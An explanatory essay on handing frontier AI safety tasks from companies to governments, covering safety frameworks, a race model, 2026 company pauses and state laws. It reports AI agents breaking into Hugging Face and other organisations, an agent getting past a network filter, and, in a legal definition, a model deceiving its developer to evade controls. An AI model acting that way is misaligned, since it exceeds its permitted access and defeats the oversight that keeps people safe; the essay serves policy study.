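# Passing responsibility for frontier AI safety from companies to governments

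## What does it mean to hand AI safety from companies to governments?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. They also do most of the work to prevent those systems from causing a disaster. They decide which dangers to look for, run the tests, interpret the results and choose whether to release the systems. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and some of the companies themselves have argued that public authorities should take over part of this work. A handoff is the transfer of a particular safety task, such as testing a model or deciding whether to release it, from a company to a public authority or a body it supervises.

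People who call for handing AI safety to governments can mean very different things, from companies filing a form with a ministry to the state owning a laboratory, so telling these proposals apart requires some vocabulary.

### How developers handle dangerous capabilities

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The text, which AGORA's archive of AI policy documents reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Lawmakers need something easier to check, so they usually define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them.

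The worry about these models is catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large damage. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the approach that several companies now take to such risks, works through one example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Suppose a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and fewer still would want to use it to kill. If a model gave expert advice to anyone who asked, the scarcity of expertise would no longer protect people. Karnofsky imagines a user with a college education but no relevant training, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months to work. The model becomes dangerous when it gives that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of succeeding with a catastrophic weapon. In September 2024 he thought that even the best models probably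 fell short of this threshold.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Karnofsky calls its core an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer waits if they are not ready. The 2024 frameworks differed considerably in how much discretion they left developers. OpenAI graded risks as low, medium, high or critical, and could release a model only if its risk was medium or below with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind listed critical capabilities and possible protections, but decided case by case which protections to apply to each capability.

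To apply a framework, the developer needs capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. The ideal test for the weapons example would give novices the model and a laboratory, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a control group. Nobody can run that test, so evaluators use laboratory tasks with harmless stand-ins or, far more often when Karnofsky wrote, questions on biology and chemistry. Answering questions is easier than coaching a weapons project, so a model that does badly on them is probably safe, while one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Even a bad score can mislead, because better prompting, further training or extra tools sometimes bring out an ability the first testers missed. Karnofsky concludes that testers will probably never fully rule out a dangerous capability, and he suggests building a buffer into frameworks and acting on early signs. A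 government that took over the testing would therefore also have to make many judgements about what the results mean.

Developers can use a model inside the company, which is called internal deployment, well before they release it to outsiders. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told US senators in 2023 that his company had waited more than six months between finishing the training of GPT-4 and deploying it, according to a collection of company statements by the research group AI Impacts (2023). A model can cause harm before its release. A thief may copy its weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Staff may also use it for automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better ones, and so create a more dangerous successor before anyone outside has seen the original.

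### Seven tasks under one name

"Responsibility for safety" covers at least seven jobs.

1. Setting the tolerable risk: somebody has to say whether the line sits at a 10 percent chance of a novice succeeding or at 1 percent, and how much damage makes a catastrophe.
2. Measuring capability, by the tests just described.
3. Judging safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and use other AI systems to watch for them. A red team, a group whose job is to break these protections, attacks them, and somebody must decide whether the team tried hard enough for its failure to count.
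4. Permitting or stopping a model, whether during training, at release or after customers have it.
5. Securing the weights. Anyone who holds them can undo the refusal training, so a theft cancels most of the work on safeguards.
6. Detecting and reporting incidents, such as a user who gets past the protections or a model that acts outside its instructions.
7. Paying for harm. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that AI services, the companies that build on them and the users should share liability according to the choices each of them controls.

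These jobs call for different skills. Measuring capability takes biologists, security specialists and a lot of access to the model. Setting the tolerable risk takes hardly any of that. It means deciding how much danger a population should accept for the sake of a technology's benefits, and a legislature has a far better claim to make that decision than a company board. But the company usually makes it. Under the Seoul commitments, each signatory sets its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate".

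### Four degrees of transfer

Each task can also move part of the way.

| Degree | Who does the task | What the public authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to government | The company | Read what the company reports |
| Outside verification | The company, while an independent body checks its work | Set the terms of the check and act on its findings |
| Public veto | The company | Overturn the company's decision |
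| Direct public control | The authority | Do the work itself |

Release approval is a rule that lets a public authority stop a release or have a model withdrawn, which gives the authority a veto over the fourth task in the list. Direct public control does not have to mean nationalisation. For example, a government laboratory that designs and runs its own tests on a model directly controls only one measurement of capability.

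Moving a single task from a company to the government may change little. Suppose a developer has trained a model, and its safety framework forbids release if the model would give a novice more than a 10 percent chance of succeeding with a catastrophic weapon. The company's evaluators estimate the chance at 6 percent. If the company is responsible for all seven tasks, it publishes a report and releases the model.

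Now suppose a public institute takes over the measuring. Its biologists get more out of the model and put the chance at 15 percent. The law only allows the institute to test, so the company replies that its safeguards will keep novices from getting the advice and releases the model on the planned date.

Suppose instead that the company still does the measuring and sets the limit, and a government agency gains the power to block a release on the public's behalf. If the company reports a figure of 6 percent against its own limit of 10 percent, the agency has no grounds to refuse, and the model is released despite the new veto.

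When the government handles both tasks, the agency finds a risk of 15 percent, which is above the limit of 10 percent, and refuses. But the company still sets the tolerable risk, so it can rewrite its framework to raise the limit to 20 percent, and the refusal no longer holds.

Before release, the company's engineers are already using the model to write code, and its weights are on the company's servers. A rule about release covers neither. Liability would apply only after the harm, and it might achieve little because no developer could pay damages on the scale of a catastrophe. As a reference point for such damage, Karnofsky cites an estimate that Covid-19 would cost the world $13.8 trillion in output by 2024.

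### What the companies said they wanted

Much of the early case for a handoff came from the companies, especially OpenAI. Statements gathered by AI Impacts show that OpenAI made proposals at all four degrees between February and June 2023. In February it wrote that major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale (disclosure) and that developers like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems (verification).

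On 16 May 2023, Altman testified at a Senate hearing on AI rules alongside an IBM executive and the psychologist Gary Marcus (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). When a senator asked the witnesses for two or three reforms, Altman first proposed an agency that would license every project above a set level of capability and could revoke a developer's licence. He also proposed safety standards that a model would have to pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it could copy itself out of the company's control, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

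Six days later, according to Quartz, he and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published "Governance of superintelligence", a post about future systems much more capable than human experts. It proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. The authority would have the power to inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The post also suggested that major governments could coordinate the leading companies by setting up a joint project for existing efforts to join. That would be direct public control, but the post listed it only as an option.

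In written answers after the hearing, Altman asked for licensing of "future generations" of the most capable models, which left out GPT-4, the model OpenAI was then selling. He also rejected a six-month pause in training, arguing that audits and standards mattered more than timing. One defence of his licensing proposal is that a licence makes sense only for models that could do serious damage, and that GPT-4 could not. But licensing only models that nobody had built yet also placed no immediate burden on OpenAI.

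Altman's later testimony favours the less generous reading. In May 2025, before a Senate with a different majority, he said that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous", as reported in Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). This hearing, unlike the earlier one, was about beating China, according to Fortune (2025), and he warned against regulation that would slow American companies down. The reversal does not refute the arguments of 2023, but it suggests that a company's support for a distant rule is poor evidence of what it will accept later.

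### Promises as drafts for law

In July 2023, meanwhile, several companies agreed to the eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have internal and external testers attack their models before major public releases, share information about dangers with one another and with government, protect unreleased weights, and report publicly on what their models could do. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Of the seven tasks, the commitments dealt with measurement, security and reporting. None of them set a level of risk at which a company would hold back a model.

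The Seoul commitments filled that gap ten months later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and in the extreme to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies were also to assess risk before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". The signatories included Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and more organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

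The deal still transferred almost no power to governments. Companies promised to disclose some information to their home governments that they would not share with the public, but they kept control of every decision. Several people who welcomed the deal saw it as a beginning. In the UK government's press release on the deal, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

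In an essay published four months after the Seoul summit, Karnofsky explains how companies' promises might become law. Companies first try out if-then commitments and learn which tests and protections are workable. Standards bodies and auditors then make the practices uniform. Once the practices have matured, which he could imagine happening in about two years (around autumn 2026), lawmakers write the proven ones into regulation. One advantage is that people who disagree about the danger can agree on the rule, because someone who expects no dangerous capability for decades should expect the rule to require little more than testing.

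One obvious weakness is that the companies being regulated write the first draft of the rules. To counter this, Karnofsky wants government institutes and independent groups to publish their own, more demanding versions for comparison. He also says the eventual rules should be stricter than anything developers would impose on themselves, because voluntary promises will not hold companies back from large commercial opportunities. His essay suggests that early commitments include an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a less careful rival is close to overtaking it. He warns that the method may not be ready if dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years.

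*The Checklist* (2024), by Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, is his own best guess at what a company like Anthropic must get done, and it makes no commitments on the company's behalf. It gives public institutions a role at two points, the first of which is the decision to release a model. Anthropic's board signs off on new frontier models, and Bowman asks why anyone outside should trust that process. He proposes testing a safety framework by imagining that a rival adopts it and puts someone in charge who thinks AI safety is mostly nonsense. The framework passes if the rival would still behave safely, or at least fail where everyone could see. He finds it hard to see how a framework could pass unless the company commits to defer to outside organisations, "potentially including government bodies", once they have the technical capacity to judge.

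The other point comes later, after AI systems have become broadly superhuman. Bowman writes that if the company still has major decisions to make by then, its main aim should be to help hand them to institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well. He does not say that these must be governments, and he allows that some may not exist yet. His checklist has no items for that period.

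A commenter on Bowman's post read this as a plan to solve the technical problem and then leave the rest to government, and called it insufficient. The commenter argued that a government in charge of such a technology might build the next, far stronger system as fast as it could, and that officials who need a plan will probably turn to the people writing plans now. That reading goes further than Bowman's text, but the second point holds either way, because a government can take over formal authority and still rely on the company for its plans.

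Bowman calls the lack of widely trusted outside judges the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic cannot directly address, since any judge the company helped to create would have a conflict of interest. Every kind of handoff has the same difficulty. The people who trained a frontier model know the most about it, but they make money when it is approved. A government has the right to decide how much danger its citizens should bear, but it knows less about the model than the company does.

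## Why can't companies manage the risk on their own?

Developers know their own models, but that isn't enough reason to leave safety to them, because they would pay for only part of the damage from a catastrophe. While a company is still testing its model, a rival may also release a comparable one. Being careful can therefore lose a company money even when it understands the danger well.

### Two companies and one decision

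Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies have each finished a frontier model and must choose between shipping it now and holding it for more safety work. If both hold or both ship, they share the market and earn 10 each. If only one ships, it earns 16 and the other earns 4. Each model shipped early adds a 1 percent chance of a disaster that does 1,000 of harm, of which the company that shipped it would bear 100. Its expected cost is therefore 1 percent of 100, or 1.

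| | Rival holds | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds | 10 | 4 |
| Company ships | 16 − 1 = 15 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

Each company does better by shipping whatever its rival does. It gets 15 rather than 10 if the rival holds, and 9 rather than 4 if the rival ships. So both ship and get 9 each, although they would have got 10 each if both had held. People outside the two companies do much worse, bearing 18 of the 20 in expected harm that two early releases create.

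Shipping earns a company 6 more than holding in either column, so holding is the better choice only when the expected cost of shipping exceeds 6. If the chance of disaster is 1 percent, the company would have to bear more than 600 of the harm. Limited liability prevents this. Shareholders can lose only what they put in, so a company worth 100 can pay out only about 100 before it is bankrupt, whatever a court awards. The same problem applies to real frontier developers, even though they are enormous. Anthropic's market value had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That is less than a tenth of Karnofsky's figure for the cost of Covid-19, and much of it would vanish if Anthropic caused a catastrophe.

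The example leaves out reputation, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks is a strong force. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which companies compete to look responsible. When a recruit says that a safety practice drew them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. In the example, a good reputation would have to be worth more than 5 to the company that holds. That is plausible for a practice that costs little, such as publishing test results, but much less plausible for one that loses the company months of sales.

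### Racing when the racers suffer too

The two companies ship because most of the harm falls on other people. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reached a similar result for teams that care about avoiding the disaster itself.

"Racing to the Precipice" models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at 1 it considers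 a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each team picks the level of safety that is best for it given what the others pick.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all the teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. Gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. Adding teams lowers *s* because each team is then less likely to be the one whose precautions matter.

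The paper also solves the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* at 2 and enmity at 1, its formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing their own or each other's capability raises the risk, because teams can then see when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to catch up. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes precautions only in proportion to its lead over the second team, so it takes very few in a close race. Adding more teams also raises the risk in almost every case. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams cut corners,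 and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. For instance, with *μ* (the importance of capability relative to risk-taking) at 4 and enmity between teams at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five.

These percentages aren't forecasts, but the AI industry looks a lot like the case with public capabilities. Anyone can test a rival's released models, and the leaders are close together. In mid-November 2026, the blogger Zvi reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon was one point behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

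The model also applies to disclosure, the mildest kind of handoff. If a law makes companies publish what their AI systems can do, their rivals learn it too, and the race may become more dangerous. Confidential reports to a government avoid that. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy between teams makes it hard for them to agree on anything. They would rather see teams merge or become less hostile.

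The model has one prize, one round, no negotiation between teams and no authority that could punish them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a newer two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the harm from losing control of AI can outweigh the benefit of winning. In some versions of that race both players pause, while in others both would like to pause but each fears that the other will carry on. Racing is therefore not inevitable, but to avoid it each side needs some way to trust that the other has stopped.

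### What a delay costs

Companies gain more from shipping first partly because a model loses its value quickly. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a policy essay, explains that developers recoup much of a model's huge training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Its author was complaining about delays imposed by the government, and he had an obvious interest in the matter because he was about to join OpenAI. But a voluntary delay uses up the same months if rivals keep to their schedules.

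Automated AI research adds to the pressure, because a company with a better model can use it to build the next one, and so a small lead can grow. The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If shipping alone earned a company 30 instead of 16 in the two-company example, it would ship while its rival held back, even if it had to pay for the entire harm of 1,000.

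Investors' interests can also conflict with safety. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Its prospectus warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. The prospectus also described a continuous, overlapping release schedule as essential to staying at the frontier, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Altman said in September that listing OpenAI in 2026 would be "ill-advised" given the concerns about safety, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

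Investors have not yet visibly punished caution. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on 30 November, the day Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model. But the stock was also being added to an index that day, which forced index funds to buy it, so Tech Trenches does not estimate how much of the rise was due to the delay. A listing may even help outsiders a little, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, and Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus.

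### A promise that depends on the lead

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has loosened it more than once. In the first version, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels and promised to define each level before reaching the one below it. In May 2025 it released a model under level 3 protections without fully meeting that promise, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. Anthropic had defined the capabilities that would trigger level 4, but not the detailed tests for early warning signs that it originally promised. The company replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

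Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the new policy, Anthropic will publish a roadmap of its safety goals and reports on the risks of its models, whatever other companies do. It recommends stronger safeguards for all frontier developers but does not promise to adopt them while others refuse.

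This is close to what the race model predicts for a leader whose rivals can see its position, and it resembles the escape clause that Karnofsky recommended in 2024. There is a decent argument for it, since if the careful companies stop and the careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the most powerful systems. But the pledge to pause mattered most in a close race, which is where it no longer applies. If every developer adopts the same condition, nobody pauses, because each is waiting for the others.

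The same split appeared in November between Anthropic's own policy and its CEO's proposal for the industry. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. So the delay he considers right is at least four times as long as his company's current one, though he says Anthropic may lengthen it.

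### What the companies stopped in 2026

Both leading developers held back in 2026, sometimes to their own detriment. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. On 18 August it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* described that run as still on hold in mid-September, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says it restarted on 28 August.

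On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got past a network filter. The company stopped that run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, so at least part of the wider pause ended within about eight weeks.

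Anthropic's first and longest delay was to its Mythos model, which it held back from February to June. In April it said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It then halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside firms and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it explained in a post on 31 August. By 26 October, when it filed its prospectus, it had also decided to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Amodei later said the start had moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

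An incident can give a company reason to stop. If the Hugging Face break-in convinced one of the two companies in the example that the chance of disaster was 7 percent and not 1 percent, its expected loss would rise from 1 to 7. Holding would then be better for it than shipping, even without a law. The pauses after incidents show that a large developer can stop quickly and survive. But most were short, and the company decided when each one ended. Each also began only after a visible failure, and a catastrophe may happen without a smaller failure first.

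Companies more rarely hold back before any outside harm has occurred, and the Mythos delay is the best evidence that they sometimes do. Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is a substantial sacrifice, but Anthropic had a lead to give up, which version 3.0 makes a condition of pausing. No company level with its rivals has yet shown that it would do the same.

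The pretraining delay is harder to judge. Amodei says that no incident prompted it and calls six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), answered similar doubts by pointing to other sacrifices, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety work. Freedom Bunker reports that dozens of technical staff have moved so far, with more than 100 to follow.

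Competitors have not slowed down to match. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Companies were quicker to copy an easier commitment, the promise of embedded evaluators, which Altman made on the same day as Amodei. But Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have given evaluators less than the full access they promised.

### Stopping together

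If stopping hurts a company only when it stops alone, the companies could try to agree to stop together. In June 2026 Anthropic called on AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

Some of the pressure came from staff. Employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei links to in his own plan. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a company has to take their objections seriously, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that OpenAI did. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September helped bring safety worries to a wider public. But employees can delay a release only at their own company. If a rival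 releases a model, their employer must still decide whether to release its own.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults as the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Current models do show what can go wrong, so he believed an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed embedded evaluators first, then common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote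 that some of the coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between rivals to delay their products can look like an agreement to restrict output. Such a promise may not be legal even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding that engineers had defended on grounds of public safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, observes that fear of a lawsuit can deter cooperation even when the fear is unfounded. He wants Congress or the regulators to create safe harbours for joint safety work, modelled on existing rules for shared research and information. After Anthropic raised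 the idea of a verified joint pause, he warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent one.

Many forms of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's refusals, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*. Altman wrote on 13 September that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws before cooperating. He was right about evaluators, whom each company can admit on its own. A shared limit on the rate of progress is different because its purpose is to make competitors slow down at the same time. If a law set the same waiting period for everyone, the companies would not need to agree on one.

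Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceXAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the essay. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, did not. He told the companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it, and that demanding regulation in return would look like blackmail. Each company is free to stop alone, and Amodei's warnings would be more convincing if Anthropic gave up more. But the agreement Sacks recommends would raise the antitrust problem, and a company that took his advice to stop while its rival continued would get a payoff of 4 to the rival's 16.

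Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would crush young companies that can't afford to comply. This suspicion is reasonable, because developers that agree to delay new models also protect sales of their existing models, and an outsider can't tell from the agreement whether its purpose is safety or sales. That is a good reason not to let the companies choose the length of the delay, but a weaker reason to have no delay, since a rule could exempt developers below a certain size.

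The political scientist Dave Karpf accepts that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower one. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he adds that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the listing. Karpf concludes that the industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself and that outside monitors need government penalties behind them. Amodei comes close to agreeing in his second essay, where he asks Congress for binding rules and writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

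President Trump responded to the September essay by saying "whoever wins AI, wins". In the race model, that view corresponds to an enmity close to 1. Amodei had said the companies would need help from the government Trump leads.

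## What have laws already transferred?

Congress has not passed the binding rules that Amodei asked for, but three states and the EU have passed laws that apply to frontier developers. California's has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's begins in stages from the same day. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The state laws mostly hold a company to promises it writes itself, while European officials can also judge a company's promises too weak.

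### Three states with one design

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the template for New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

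SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escape the control of its developer or user.

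New York and Illinois use these definitions almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because of this similarity and because developers will offer their models in all three states. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, instead see an emerging patchwork. The main duties are nearly identical, but the deadlines and checks differ.

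| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
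| Who checks compliance | The attorney general, by suing | The attorney general, by suing, and the new office | An independent auditor, every year |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Civil penalties, with a separate amount for repeat violations |

In all three states, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published.

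The laws also partly cover internal deployment. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. California lets the company specify the schedule, while New York and Illinois must agree to it.

The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

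- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- a loss of control that kills or injures someone;
- theft of the weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If thieves copied a model's weights, the developer would therefore not have to report the theft as an incident until somebody was hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so a similar one would probably count as a reportable incident only if the agents had also deceived their own developer. But when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

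The public sees little of this. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and each state will instead publish anonymised annual summaries. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, New York's in 2028, and Illinois's in 2029.

### Promises that the company writes

Under all of these laws, a large developer writes its own framework and must publish and follow it, and the state can punish a breach. In Karnofsky's plan, standards bodies first make practices uniform. The states skipped that step and required companies to keep their commitments without deciding what those commitments should be.

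Suppose a company's framework allows it to release a model unless the model would give a novice more than a 50 percent chance of building a biological weapon. From its tests, the company estimates the chance at 30 percent. It publishes its framework, summarises the tests in its release report and puts the model on sale. The company has followed its framework, and none of the three laws forbids the release.

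Now suppose a strict rival has set its own limit at 5 percent. Its model tests at 6 percent, and the rival releases it anyway to meet a deadline. The rival's model is far safer than the lenient company's, but only the rival faces a penalty, because it has broken its own framework and the lenient company has not.

A company that worries about penalties can therefore protect itself by promising less. It can also weaken a promise it has already made, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a developer dropped a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, SB 53 would require an explanation but would not prevent the change.

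SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" its thresholds, so the company need not give a number. This weakens the best defence of letting companies set their own limits, which is that a company would be embarrassed to publish a limit of 50 percent because its staff, customers, rivals and legislators considering stricter laws would see it. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is a little more demanding, because the company must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic.

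The ban on materially false or misleading statements may do more good. The lenient company could not tell the public that its model gave novices almost no help when its own tests showed otherwise, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. SB 53 gives officials no power to inspect or test a model, so the attorney general will depend heavily on insiders to learn about such tests. The law protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

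Even a proven breach costs a company little. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

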